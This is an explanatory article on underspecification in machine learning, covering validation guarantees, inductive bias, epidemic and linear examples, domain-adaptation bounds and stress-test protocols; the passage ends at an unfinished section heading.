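# How inductive biases reduce underspecification, and when validation then predicts deployment behaviour

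## What underspecification is and what a validation score guarantees

Underspecification in machine learning occurs when many different models do equally well on the same pre-release test but behave differently in use. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2022), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, identified it as a key reason why systems with strong test results go wrong in real-world settings. Developers usually treat models with equal test scores as interchangeable. When the models differ in ways the test does not measure, the score does not determine which behaviour users will get. That must be determined by something else, such as an assumption in the training method or extra information about the task.

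### Pipelines, predictors and validation

Suppose a developer wants software that tells malignant moles from benign ones. She gathers photographs with diagnoses attached and sets some of them aside. She chooses a type of neural network and runs an optimiser, an algorithm that adjusts the network's numerical weights step by step until its outputs match the diagnoses. The weights start at random values set by a number called the seed. She scores the trained network by counting its errors on the photographs she set aside. D'Amour and colleagues call the whole procedure of training and validating a model a pipeline. Each trained model that the pipeline returns is a predictor. Running the pipeline again with a different seed returns another predictor, with different weights and often nearly the same score.

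Validation measures a trained model's performance, before deployment, on examples that played no part in its training. Developers usually split one collection of data at random into training and validation sets, so the validation examples normally come from the training distribution, the same mix of inputs and outcomes that produced the training data. They can also split the data by date. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, suggests training on earlier product reviews and validating on later ones to estimate how much the reviews change over time.

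The deployment distribution is the distribution of inputs and outcomes when the model is in use. A distribution shift is any difference between it and the training distribution. Seldin gives the example of a language model trained on *The Wall Street Journal* and then used on Twitter. Both are in English and people read both easily, but the model's accuracy can change dramatically from one to the other.

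Validation does not change the model, whereas test-time adaptation keeps adjusting the model's weights using the unlabelled inputs it receives in use. Errors can't be counted without labels, so a common method instead lowers the entropy of the model's predictions, which is low when the model puts nearly all its probability on one answer. *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (Shamsi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports five runs of one such method on images with severe zoom blur, with only the seed changed. Final entropy ranged only from 0.241 to 0.249, while accuracy ranged from 32.9% to 45.1%. Adaptation can therefore be underspecified too, and low entropy cannot replace a validation score.

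The near-optimal set contains every predictor that the developer's pipeline could return with a validation error below some threshold, say 5%. The idea is older than the word "underspecification" and has several names. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) connects D'Amour and colleagues' work with research on "Rashomon sets", "predictive multiplicity" and the "version space", the set of hypotheses that a learner has not yet ruled out.

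A large near-optimal set is harmless if its members all behave alike. Two networks can have different weights and still give the same answer to every input. The pipeline is underspecified when the set contains predictors that behave differently outside the training distribution. One measure of how much this matters is the deployment spread, the gap between the best and worst deployment error in the set. Ordinary validation cannot reveal this spread because every member has passed it. Revealing it takes a stress test, which checks behaviour that ordinary validation does not. D'Amour and colleagues found large differences on such tests between predictors from pipelines that differed only in their seed.

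### What the guarantee covers

Validation does carry a guarantee, and a precise one. Take a predictor h that the developer fixed before looking at the validation data. Let L(h) be its true error rate, the probability that it errs on a new example from the training distribution, and let L̂(h) be the share of the n validation examples that it gets wrong. The argument needs two assumptions: the validation examples are independent draws from one distribution, and future examples come from that same distribution. Each validation example then works like one toss of a biased coin that lands "error" with probability L(h). From Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on how far an average of independent tosses can stray from the true rate, Seldin derives that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

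L(h) ≤ L̂(h) + √( ln(1/δ) / 2n ).

With 10,000 validation examples and δ = 0.05, the square root is about 0.012. So, at 95% confidence, a predictor with a validation error of 5% has a true error of at most about 6.2%.

Developers usually compare many predictors and keep the best, so the winning score tends to overstate how good that predictor is. Seldin likens this to choosing an archer for a competition after a single trial shot each. With enough weak archers, one of them will probably hit the bullseye by luck. For M candidates the guarantee still holds, but with a wider margin, because ln(M/δ) replaces ln(1/δ). The margin grows slowly, in the same example from 1.2 percentage points for one predictor to about 2.0 for a hundred and 2.9 for a million. The alternative is to score the winner on fresh data. Seldin adds that a developer who dislikes one method's test score and switches to another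 has used the test set for selection, so the data are no longer fresh even if they are still called the "test set".

As *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) points out, a bound of this kind depends, for a given validation set, only on the validation error and the sample size. Two predictors with the same score therefore get the same guarantee, whatever features of the input they rely on. A larger validation set narrows the margin, which gives stronger evidence that every member of the near-optimal set is accurate on the training distribution, but it does little to tell the members apart.

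The guarantee also covers only average performance. If photographs from one old camera make up 2% of the training distribution, a predictor can misread all of them and lose 2 percentage points of accuracy. It could then have a good validation score and still be useless to a clinic that owns only that camera.

Good scores guarantee some agreement between predictors, as long as the distribution stays the same. Wherever two predictors disagree, at least one is wrong, so two predictors that each err on 5% of the training distribution can disagree on at most 10% of it. This limit doesn't hold on a different distribution, because inputs that were rare or absent in training contribute almost nothing to either error rate, and the predictors may disagree on all of them.

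The assumption that future examples come from the same distribution can fail even when nothing in the world changes. Nickel (2024), in *No Free Delivery Service*, stresses that testers infer a model's general error from held-out data rather than measure it. This inference is sound without further assumptions when they draw test cases at random from the target distribution. But many modern datasets are gathered from what a social system has already produced. For example, a film service has ratings mostly for popular films, from users who chose them or saw them recommended, but it may need to predict how any user would rate any film. Nickel proves that in such settings, without strong assumptions about people's preferences, no estimate of error from the available data is valid for the vast majority of user–film pairs.

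That result depends on the target distribution. Nickel weights every possible pair equally, so obscure films count as much as famous ones. A service that only needs to predict ratings for the kinds of choices its users already make is much closer to the case the guarantee covers. A validation score therefore means little without a stated target distribution.

### Inductive bias

An inductive bias is whatever makes a learning procedure favour some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. The definition goes back to Tom Mitchell, who in 1980 described bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from strict consistency with the observed examples. Gordon and Desjardins quote Mitchell's definition at the start of their survey and then broaden it.

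Mitchell introduced the notion because, he argued, learning is impossible without it. Suppose each input consists of three yes-or-no features, so there are eight possible inputs, and the task is to label each one positive or negative. There are 2⁸ = 256 ways to label all eight. A learner with no bias starts with all 256 as candidates and discards only those that contradict the data. After it has seen labels for five inputs, eight candidates remain, one for each way of labelling the other three. Four of the eight label any given unseen input positive, and four label it negative. After seven inputs, two candidates remain, and they label the last input differently. However much data the learner has, the remaining candidates split evenly on every input it hasn't seen, so it can only repeat the labels it was given. To generalise, a learner must have some basis beyond fit to the data for preferring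 one candidate to another.

Seldin quantifies the same difficulty. Suppose a learner must predict from a student's identity number whether the student was born on an even or an odd day. There are 2n students, and the learner observes n of them and may choose any mapping from numbers to answers. It will find a mapping that makes no errors on its sample. But it has not seen at least half of the students and can only guess their answers, so its expected error is at least one in four. A bias would not help here, because identity numbers presumably have nothing to do with birthdays. Bias makes generalisation possible, but how well the learner generalises depends on how well the bias fits the task.

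Inductive biases differ in strength. A hard constraint rules out some solutions, such as curves for a model that can only represent straight lines. A soft preference makes some solutions more likely without ruling out the rest. For example, an optimiser tends to find small weights even when large ones would fit the data equally well.

In statistics, "bias" often means systematic error, and in ethics it often means unfair treatment. Waters and Honenberger (2024), in *AI Biases as Asymmetries*, distinguish these meanings and argue that none of them should count as bad by definition. On their account, a learner has to treat some hypotheses unequally to go beyond its training data, which is also Mitchell's point. An inductive bias in this sense implies neither error nor unfairness, though a badly chosen one can lead to both.

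A more troublesome ambiguity is that machine learning papers use "inductive bias" for two different things. For Mitchell, bias belongs to the learning procedure and can be described before training starts. The 2020 preprint of D'Amour and colleagues' paper also refers to the inductive biases "encoded by the trained model", meaning the structure a particular predictor has learned, such as a tendency to classify animals by texture rather than shape. Two runs of one pipeline share the procedure's assumptions but can still produce one predictor that relies on texture and another that relies on shape. It is clearer to keep "inductive bias" for the procedure and to call the structure in the trained model "what the predictor has learned". Underspecification then means that the data and the procedure's biases together leave open some aspect of what the predictor learns that matters in deployment.

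Mitchell's argument implies that every working pipeline has biases, even an underspecified one. An underspecified pipeline's biases leave the relevant choice open or settle it for reasons unrelated to the task. *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (D'Amour and Heller, 2021) describes the problem as a gap between the requirements practitioners have in mind and those the pipeline enforces. Where there is a gap, the finished model's properties may depend on the seed, the order of the data or even the hardware.

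### Underspecified and structural failure

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish deployment failures caused by underspecification from those caused by a structural mismatch between training and deployment. The near-optimal set can be used to tell them apart. Suppose that some predictor would work well in deployment. If it is in the near-optimal set, but the pipeline returns a bad predictor with an equally good validation score, the failure is due to underspecification. If it is outside the set because its validation score is worse than that of predictors that will fail in deployment, the failure is structural. In that case, the pipeline selects predictors as its developer intended, but by a criterion that doesn't suit the deployment.

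Ink on skin can lead to a structural failure. Doctors often mark a suspicious mole with violet ink before removing it. If ink appears more often in training photographs of melanomas than in those of harmless moles, a network can lower its error by responding to it. Ink is then a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in training but not in deployment. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (Winkler et al., 2019) tested a network already approved as a medical device in Europe, using photographs of 107 benign moles and 23 melanomas taken first without ink and then with it. The network correctly cleared 84.1% of the benign moles without ink but only 45.8% of the same moles with ink, so false alarms rose from 17 to 58. Cropping the marked photographs to show only the mole raised the figure to 97.2%, or three false alarms.

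Because each mole served as its own control, the comparison leaves little doubt that the ink raised the network's melanoma scores. The reason is less certain. Winkler and colleagues suggest as a possible cause that ink was more common in the melanoma images among the more than 120,000 used for training. The failure is structural if ink improves predictions on the training distribution beyond what the mole itself reveals. Suppose a network that uses only the mole can reach 90% accuracy and one that also uses ink can reach 94%. Any threshold above 90% then excludes the network the clinic needs, and selection by validation score favours the one that uses ink. If the mole alone were enough for 94%, both networks would pass and the same failure would be a case of underspecification.

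The two kinds of failure therefore need different remedies. To fix a structural failure, the developer has to change the data or the objective, for instance by cropping the training images, and must expect a lower score on validation data that still contain the shortcut. An underspecified pipeline can already produce a good solution with no loss of validation score, so the remedy is to make the pipeline favour that solution.

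### An epidemic in its early days

Underspecification does not require a neural network. D'Amour and colleagues illustrate it with a model of an epidemic that has only two unknown numbers. The model divides a population into people who are susceptible, infected or recovered, and follows the share of each over time. Let s be the susceptible share and i the infected share. An infected person passes the disease on at a rate β per day while everyone else is still susceptible, and stays infected for D days on average. The infected share then changes at the rate

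di/dt = βsi − i/D.

At the start, almost everyone is susceptible, so s is close to 1 and the equation reduces to di/dt = (β − 1/D)i. Infections therefore grow exponentially at rate β − 1/D. Early case counts can be used to estimate this difference, but they provide almost no information about β and D separately.

Suppose the counts show growth of 0.2 a day, so cases double about every three and a half days. The pair β = 0.4 and D = 5 fits, since 0.4 − 1/5 = 0.2, and so does the pair β = 0.3 and D = 10, since 0.3 − 1/10 = 0.2. If a modeller holds out some of the early days for validation, both pairs will predict them equally well. Even when one person in a thousand is infected, growth has slowed by only about 0.4% of its initial value under the first pair and 0.2% under the second, far too little to detect in real case counts.

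The forecasts part ways later. What governs the course of the epidemic is R = βD, the number of people that one infected person infects at the outset. Susceptible people leave their group at the rate βsi, and dividing the equation for i by this rate gives the change in infections for each change in the susceptible share: di/ds = −1 + 1/(Rs). Starting from s = 1 and hardly any infections, this integrates to i = 1 − s + ln(s)/R. Infections stop growing when each case produces exactly one more, at s = 1/R, and so the largest share of the population infected at any one time is

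1 − 1/R − ln(R)/R.

For β = 0.4 and D = 5, R is 2 and the peak is about 15%. For β = 0.3 and D = 10, R is 3 and the peak is about 30%. In a city of a million people, about 150,000 people would be ill at once in the first case and 300,000 in the second. Stopping the growth at the outset would require cutting transmission by half in the first case and by two thirds in the second.

Nor are these the only two candidates. Every D has a β that matches the observed growth, and R then equals 1 + 0.2D.

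| Duration of infection D (days) | Transmission rate β (per day) | R | Peak share infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.70 | 1.4 | 5% |
| 5 | 0.40 | 2.0 | 15% |
| 10 | 0.30 | 3.0 | 30% |
| 20 | 0.25 | 5.0 | 48% |

The near-optimal set is a curve of pairs that all fit the early data about equally well. If a modeller uses an optimiser to find the best fit, the pair it returns will depend largely on where the search started. The forecast will look as definite as any other, even though an arbitrary starting value determined the height of its peak.

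Information from outside the case counts removes the ambiguity, as D'Amour and colleagues point out. Doctors can follow individual patients and record how long they stay infectious (D). If D is five days, then β must be 0.4, R must be 2 and the peak must be about 15%. The model fits the early counts exactly as well as before, so the validation score has not improved, but only one forecast remains. Rough knowledge also helps. If D is between four and six days, the peak is between about 12% and 19%. But the outside information has to be right. A modeller who fixes D at five days when it is really ten will forecast half the real peak, and won't be able to detect the mistake from the early case counts.

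## The conditions under which validation predicts deployment

In any pipeline, a validation score predicts deployment behaviour only if the predictors that pass validation behave alike in deployment and their shared behaviour is correct. In the epidemic example, fixing the duration of infection met the first condition by leaving only one forecast, but that forecast was correct only if the duration was. A developer can use unlabelled inputs from the deployment setting to check whether the predictors agree. Checking whether they are correct requires labels from that setting, or an assumption used in place of labels.

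### Deployment spread and disagreement

Let V(h) be the error of a predictor h on the training distribution, which validation estimates, and let D(h) be its error on the deployment distribution. To keep sampling error out of the argument, suppose the validation set is large enough to measure V(h) exactly. The near-optimal set for a threshold ε is then given by V(h) ≤ ε, and its deployment spread is

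S(ε) = max D(h) − min D(h),

where the maximum and minimum run over that set. If the spread is 3 percentage points, a developer who learns the deployment error of one member knows the error of every other member to within 3 points.

In classification, where the error is the probability of a wrong answer, disagreement limits the spread. Take two predictors, h and g. If h gets an input wrong and g gets it right, they must have given different answers. So the inputs that h gets wrong are all either inputs that g also gets wrong or inputs on which the two disagree, and therefore

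D(h) ≤ D(g) + Pr[h(x) ≠ g(x)],

where x is a deployment input. The same holds with h and g exchanged, so the two deployment errors differ by at most the probability of disagreement. The spread is then at most the largest disagreement between any two members of the near-optimal set. No labels appear in that probability, so a developer can estimate it for any pair of predictors by running both on unlabelled deployment inputs.

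The rate at which two predictors disagree is an upper limit on the difference between their error rates, but the actual difference can be smaller. Two predictors can disagree on 20% of inputs and have the same 10% error rate if they are wrong on different inputs. Even perfect agreement doesn't limit the error rate itself, since two identical predictors can both be wrong on every input.

### What a constraint does to the spread

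Suppose a developer adds a hard constraint that rules out some predictors and changes nothing else in the pipeline, including the threshold ε. The new near-optimal set is then a subset of the old one. As long as it contains at least one predictor, its highest deployment error is no higher than before and its lowest is no lower, so the spread cannot widen. But the constraint may have narrowed the spread by removing the predictors that do best in deployment rather than the worst.

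This argument can fail if the threshold depends on the best model in the class. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues, 2026) uses such a threshold, defining near-optimal models as those whose loss is within a tolerance τ of the lowest in the class. For example, a class might contain three predictors: A, with 5% error in validation and 10% in deployment; B, with 8% and 12%; and C, with 9% and 40%. With a tolerance of one percentage point, only A is near-optimal, so the spread in deployment error is zero. If a constraint rules out A, B becomes the best model and the limit rises from 6% to 9%. C then passes too, and the spread increases to 28 points. Had the limit stayed at 6%, no predictor would have passed, and the developer would have seen that the constraint reduces accuracy.

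*Predicting is not Understanding* (Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad, 2022) uses fixed thresholds. It defines the "degree of underspecification" as the share of a model class, by volume, occupied by the largest group of models that all have low training and validation error but give different answers on nearly every shifted input. This measures how far the data leave the choice of model open, while the deployment spread measures how much that choice could matter. A pipeline could therefore have a large spread even if only a tiny share of its models are bad.

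### A linear example

A model with two weights is enough to show all of this. It receives two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. In the training distribution x₂ always equals x₁, and the correct answer y is x₁. Scale the inputs so that the average of x₁² is 1, and measure error by the average squared difference between prediction and answer. The validation error is then

V = (w₁ + w₂ − 1)²,

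which is zero for every pair of weights that add up to 1. In deployment y is still x₁, but x₂ is now −x₁. The model predicts (w₁ − w₂)x₁, so its error is (w₁ − w₂ − 1)². For weights that add up to 1, this simplifies to

D = 4w₂².

The weights that pass validation form a line, and the deployment error along it ranges from zero to arbitrarily large values. So if the pipeline could return any point on the line, the spread in deployment error would be infinite.

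The point it returns depends on the optimiser. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the slope of the training error with respect to that weight. Here the slope is 2(w₁ + w₂ − 1) for both weights, so every step changes them by the same amount and their difference stays constant. Starting from w₁ = w₂ = 0, gradient descent ends at w₁ = w₂ = ½. This model has a perfect validation score, but in deployment the two terms cancel, so it predicts 0 for every input and has an error of 1.

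| What determines the solution | w₁ | w₂ | Validation error | Deployment error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start with w₁ − w₂ = 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.64 |
| Start at zero | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Start with w₁ − w₂ = −0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 1.44 |
| Constraint w₂ = 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Constraint w₁ = 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 |

If the starting difference varies between −0.2 and 0.2, the spread is 1.44 − 0.64 = 0.8. For squared error, the disagreement limit is that the square roots of two predictors' errors differ by at most the root-mean-square difference between their predictions. The runs at the two ends of this range predict 0.2x₁ and −0.2x₁ in deployment. The root-mean-square difference between these predictions is 0.4, which is exactly the difference between the square roots of their errors, 0.8 and 1.2.

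If every run starts with all weights at zero, the spread between runs disappears. A developer could train the model ten times, get the same weights each time and conclude that the result is reliable, although all ten models have a deployment error of 1. Agreement between runs shows that the pipeline consistently produces the same solution, but this may be due to a convention about where to start rather than a fact about the task.

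Each of the two constraints also leaves a single predictor, so there is no spread. Both predictors have a perfect validation score, but in deployment the one with w₂ = 0 has an error of 0 and the one with w₁ = 0 has an error of 4. Validation cannot show which constraint is right, because the training data are equally consistent with a label that follows x₂. If the label follows x₂ in deployment, the error becomes 4w₁² and the two results swap.

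The solution that gradient descent reaches from zero has an error of 1 in both cases, and no predictor can guarantee less. For any prediction p, the squared errors in the two cases are (p − x₁)² and (p + x₁)², and their average, p² + x₁², is lowest when p = 0. A developer who imposes one of the constraints gives up this guarantee for the chance of a perfect model, so she needs some reason to think she has picked the right one. A single labelled deployment example with nonzero x₁ would show which constraint is right.

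Models can be underspecified without duplicate inputs like x₁ and x₂, which are an extreme case because they are exact copies in training. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour and colleagues analyse a network whose first layer has random, fixed weights and whose second layer learns. As the network and the dataset grow large together, two such networks with independent first layers have indistinguishable errors on the training distribution. Yet a small shift of the inputs can roughly triple the error of one and barely affect the other. D'Amour and colleagues choose this worst-case shift for one particular network, so the result shows that networks with equal scores can have different weaknesses, but not how often deployment exposes them.

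### A bound on deployment error

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, derived a bound that contains both conditions, agreement and correctness, as separate terms. It covers classification with two labels. For every predictor h in a model class H,

D(h) ≤ V(h) + ½Δ + λ.

The first term, V(h), is the error on the training distribution, which validation estimates. The divergence Δ compares inputs from the two distributions without using their labels. The quantity ½Δ is the largest gap, over all pairs of predictors in H, between the probability that the two disagree on a training input and the probability that they disagree on a deployment input. The last term, λ, is the lowest joint error, V(g) + D(g), that any single predictor g in H achieves. It is small only if some predictor in H does well in both settings. When a developer estimates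 Δ from a finite number of unlabelled inputs, the bound has a further term that shrinks as that number grows.

The proof uses the disagreement argument twice. Let g be the predictor with the lowest joint error. The deployment error of h is at most that of g plus the probability that h and g disagree on a deployment input. That probability is at most ½Δ higher than it is for a training input. They can disagree on a training input only where at least one of them is wrong, which happens with probability at most V(h) + V(g). The deployment error of h is therefore at most V(h) + ½Δ + V(g) + D(g), where the last two terms sum to λ.

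The same steps limit how much deployment error can vary within the near-optimal set. Two predictors in the set disagree on at most 2ε of the training distribution, so they disagree on at most 2ε + ½Δ of the deployment distribution, and their deployment errors differ by at most that amount. A small divergence therefore ensures that the predictors agree in deployment, while λ measures how well the best predictor in the class can do on both distributions together.

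The linear example becomes a classification task if the label is the sign of x₁. If h₁ predicts the sign of x₁ and h₂ predicts the sign of x₂, they agree on every training input but on no deployment input.

| Model class | V(h) | ½Δ | λ | Bound on D(h) | Actual D(h) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ and h₂ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 for h₁, 1 for h₂ |
| h₁ only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| h₂ only | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

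With both predictors in the class, the bound is useless, because no error can exceed 1. Removing either one reduces the divergence to zero. Removing h₂ leaves λ at zero and gives a perfect guarantee, but removing h₁ raises λ to 1. In general, shrinking the class can lower Δ but not raise it, because fewer pairs of predictors could disagree, and can raise λ but not lower it, because there are fewer candidates for the best joint predictor.

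Unfortunately, a developer cannot measure λ without deployment labels. Validation gives V(h), and she can estimate a divergence of this kind without labels by training a classifier to tell training inputs from deployment inputs. Both may improve after she adds a constraint while λ increases undetected. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) describes this risk for methods that train a network to hide which domain an input came from. Hiding the domain reduces the divergence but can increase λ if the domain carries information about the label.

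The divergence depends on the worst pair of models in the class, which may be unrelated to the model a developer plans to release. In *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, Rosenfeld and Garg (2023) fix that model and train a second model, the critic, to agree with it on training inputs and disagree with it on deployment inputs. The rise in disagreement from training to deployment replaces ½Δ + λ in the bound. Apart from sampling error, the bound then holds if the released model's disagreement with the true labels rises no more than its disagreement with the critic. Rosenfeld and Garg defend this assumption on the grounds that the critic is trained to maximise the rise, while the true labels are not chosen to do so.

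The assumption can still fail if the critic comes from too narrow a class. If the developer releases h₂ and the only available critic is also h₂, the estimated deployment error is 0 when the real error is 1, because h₂ never disagrees with itself. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) adds that the accuracy of the bound depends on how well training finds the strongest critic. *ODD* (2025), a later refinement, needs an extra λ term when the correct labels differ between the two settings.

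### Why both conditions are necessary

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, considered learners with labelled training examples and unlabelled deployment inputs. They proved that neither a small divergence nor a small joint error is enough without the other, so a better proof could not remove either condition. This holds even under the popular assumption of covariate shift, where the inputs change but the probability of each label for a given input stays the same.

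The pair h₁ and h₂ shows why a small joint error is not enough. If deployment labels follow the sign of x₁, h₁ is perfect in both training and deployment, and if they follow the sign of x₂, h₂ is, so λ is zero in either case. The learner receives the same data in both cases. Any classifier it returns labels each deployment input correctly in exactly one of them, so its two deployment error rates add up to 1 and at least one is 50% or more. Covariate shift holds in both cases, because no deployment input appears in training and so no label has changed.

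For the opposite failure, a small divergence with a large joint error, they placed training and deployment inputs alternately along a line. Say there are 1,000 of each, with every training point labelled 0 and every deployment point labelled 1. The models are thresholds, which predict 1 below some point and 0 above it. Two thresholds disagree only on the stretch between them, and any stretch contains almost equal numbers of training and deployment points, so ½Δ is only 0.001. A threshold can classify either set perfectly, but none does well on both, and the lowest joint error is 0.999. A model with a perfect validation score is therefore wrong on almost every deployment input, even though this class of models can barely distinguish the two sets of inputs.

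Giving more weight to the training examples that resemble deployment inputs can raise or lower deployment accuracy, depending on whether the labelling has changed. In another of their constructions, training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with label 0 between 0.7 and 0.9 and label 1 elsewhere. All deployment inputs lie above 0.9. The best threshold on the training data is 0.7, so the model predicts 0 for every deployment input. If the deployment labels are 1, as in training, these predictions are all wrong, and reweighting corrects them all. If the labels above 0.9 have changed to 0, the original model is always right and reweighting makes it always wrong. The training examples and the unlabelled deployment inputs are identical in the two cases, so the developer must already know whether the labelling has changed to decide whether to reweight.

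### Choosing between models by validation score

Developers also use validation to choose between models. For this, they may not need a guarantee about any one model, only that the model with the better validation score also does better in deployment. Teney and colleagues argue that in-domain validation cannot justify even that without further assumptions. They reason that, by the definition of underspecification, models in the near-optimal set have nearly equal validation scores. Choosing by score therefore does not control how the chosen model behaves on shifted data, which depends on whatever else influenced training.

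Teney and colleagues give the example of photographs showing birds in nature and cars in cities. A model can label them by the shape of the object or by the background, and both methods work equally well on held-out photographs from the same collection. To recognise a bird in a street, the model needs to use shape. But they point out that colour or texture may be the better guide for traffic signs or for outlining structures in medical images. Preferring shape is therefore not safe for every task, and choosing the right feature requires information about the particular task.

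They also looked for the effect in Camelyon17, a benchmark that tests whether models can detect tumours in tissue images from hospitals absent from their training data. Across their models, accuracy on the training hospitals was uncorrelated with accuracy on either of two groups of new hospitals. They had trained these models to rely on different features, so the result is better evidence of which models the near-optimal set can contain than of which models ordinary training produces. A small number of labelled images from the new hospitals was enough to choose among the models. Accuracy on 1% of the test hospitals' images, fewer than 1,000, had a correlation of 99.87% with accuracy on the rest.

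Validation scores may still be useful in practice. Some studies report strong correlations between scores before and after a shift, and Teney and colleagues accept that structure in real-world data may make validation a workable heuristic. They object to relying on it where nobody has established that this structure is present. They are similarly cautious about good results on shifted data, because in an underspecified setting a model can do well on one shift by accident and fail on the next.

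Aguilar and colleagues quantify how little selection can achieve when two explanations are nearly identical in training. Suppose two possible processes generate the data, their outputs differ by ε on average (in the root-mean-square sense) over the training inputs, and each observation has random noise of size σ. For any rule that uses n training observations to decide which process is real, the probability of a correct decision in the harder of the two cases is at most

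Φ(√n · ε / 2σ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Cross-validation and held-out loss are both rules of this kind. If ε is one hundredth of σ, the limit is 52% with 100 observations and 69% with 10,000. With a million it is practically 100%, so more data does help if the processes differ at all on the training inputs. In the linear example they don't differ, ε is zero and the limit stays at 50% for ever.

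Even without noise, a model that fits well within its training range may be wrong outside it. Aguilar and colleagues trained models on the sine function between −π and π, where a polynomial of degree nine matches it to within about 1%, and tested them between π and 3π. A neural network that received the raw input had an error of 0.3% in the training range and 155.9% outside it. When the same network received the sine and cosine of the input instead, its error was 0.3% in both ranges. Those inputs build in the assumption that the function repeats, which is true of sine. If the polynomial had been the true function, the second network's predictions outside the training range would have been off by 99.8%.

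### No free lunch under arbitrary shift

Results of this kind are "no free lunch" theorems, which show that no learner can succeed on every possible task. One version, in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026), uses a counting argument like Mitchell's.

No method can promise in advance to find a good predictor. But if the distribution doesn't change, a developer can test the predictor she has on random held-out examples, and the guarantee from Hoeffding's inequality holds whatever the true function is. If her inductive bias was wrong, the test will show it. If the distribution can shift arbitrarily, she loses this check too.

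Zhao gives a short proof that good validation results don't guarantee good performance on a group of inputs that occurs in deployment but never in training or validation. Suppose two versions of the task have opposite labels on this group and the same labels everywhere else. The training and validation data are identical in both versions, so any learner that uses only those data returns the same predictor. For each input in the group, that predictor is wrong in one of the two versions. If the group makes up 30% of deployment inputs, the predictor must err on at least 15% of all deployment inputs in one version, however well it did in validation.

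A small model class does not protect against arbitrary shifts. In *Hierarchical Domain Generalization*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove that for any class of more than two rules on an infinite set of inputs, no amount of training data is enough for every way of dividing the inputs into training and test regions. Suppose there are three rules that give yes-or-no answers. On each input, at least two of them must agree, so some pair agrees on infinitely many inputs. A training set made up of those inputs cannot distinguish that pair, however large it is. Yang and colleagues conclude that a guarantee applies to a model class together with a particular division of the inputs. For example, a proof that a model trained on short additions will handle longer ones does not cover other kinds of shift.

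Unlabelled deployment inputs don't remove the difficulty either. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) shows that, under unrestricted shift, collecting more of them improves the estimate of the input distribution but doesn't show how labels depend on inputs. In the linear example, the developer could see from such inputs that x₂ has become −x₁ and that her candidate models now disagree, but she still wouldn't know which to use. Assumptions about the shift help because they rule out some of the deployment distributions that fit what she has observed.

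One such assumption is that the correct labels do not change and no kind of input is more than B times as common in deployment as in training. Each kind of mistake can then become at most B times as common, so D(h) ≤ B · V(h) for every predictor, and validation is informative even if many predictors remain. The clinic's old camera supplied 2% of the training photographs. If it supplies 20% in deployment, and the pictures from each camera are otherwise like those in training, B is 10 and a validation error of 1% guarantees a deployment error of at most 10%. If the clinic uses only the old camera, B is 50 and the bound rises to 50%. No such B exists in the linear example, because nonzero inputs with x₂ = −x₁ never occur in training.

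## Measuring underspecification by retraining and stress tests

The deployment spread depends on every predictor in the near-optimal set, and for a neural network nobody can list them all. A developer can instead sample the set by running her pipeline several times, then compare the resulting models on inputs that ordinary validation leaves out. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, by D'Amour and colleagues, turned this idea into an experimental protocol and applied it to models of images, medical records, genes and language. Its experiments provided the original evidence that underspecification affects practical systems. Later studies support this finding, but they also show that chance variation on a small test set is easily mistaken for a difference between models.

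### The protocol

The experimenter retrains a pipeline many times, varying one arbitrary choice, usually the random seed. She checks that the retrained models have nearly equal validation scores, so that all of them belong to the near-optimal set, and then runs each one on stress tests. If the stress-test scores are far more spread out than the validation scores, the pipeline does not fully determine the tested behaviour.

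D'Amour and colleagues compare the size of this variation with the variation in validation scores or, where the scales differ, with an external reference such as the gap between different types of model. They also calculate the rank correlation between validation and stress-test scores, which is 1 when both rank the models identically and near 0 when the rankings are unrelated. A high correlation would mean that a stricter validation threshold could screen out the models that fail. Finally, they check that the differences between models are systematic and not due to chance in the choice of test examples.

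Comparing failures across retrained models helps to identify their cause. A structural failure should look much the same in every model, whereas scores that vary widely between models suggest underspecification. Uniform scores don't rule out underspecification, though, as the linear example showed when every run started at zero.

### Three kinds of stress test

A stratified test divides an ordinary test set into groups and compares a model's performance across them. Sorting the mole photographs by camera, for instance, would expose a model that fails on the old camera. A shifted test uses data that differ from the training distribution in a specific way, such as photographs with added noise or scans from a new machine. A contrastive test changes individual inputs and checks whether the predictions change as they should. Winkler and colleagues' comparison of the same moles with and without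 ink was a contrastive test. Stratified and shifted tests usually measure accuracy, which requires labels. A contrastive test does not need labels if the experimenter knows how the change should affect the prediction.

D'Amour and colleagues ran a contrastive test on networks that use hospital records to predict acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead. The timing of a blood test partly reflects ward routine, which differs between hospitals and may change, so they shifted patients' records to another time of day and deleted blood tests with no direct bearing on the diagnosis. When they shifted records from the early morning to the afternoon, one network switched 394 predictions from "not at risk" to "at risk". Another network, which differed only in its random seed, switched 764, and only 103 of the switches were common to both. Kidney function itself varies over the day, so even a perfect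 model might change some predictions, but the two networks had clearly learned to rely on timing and test orders in different ways.

### Image classifiers

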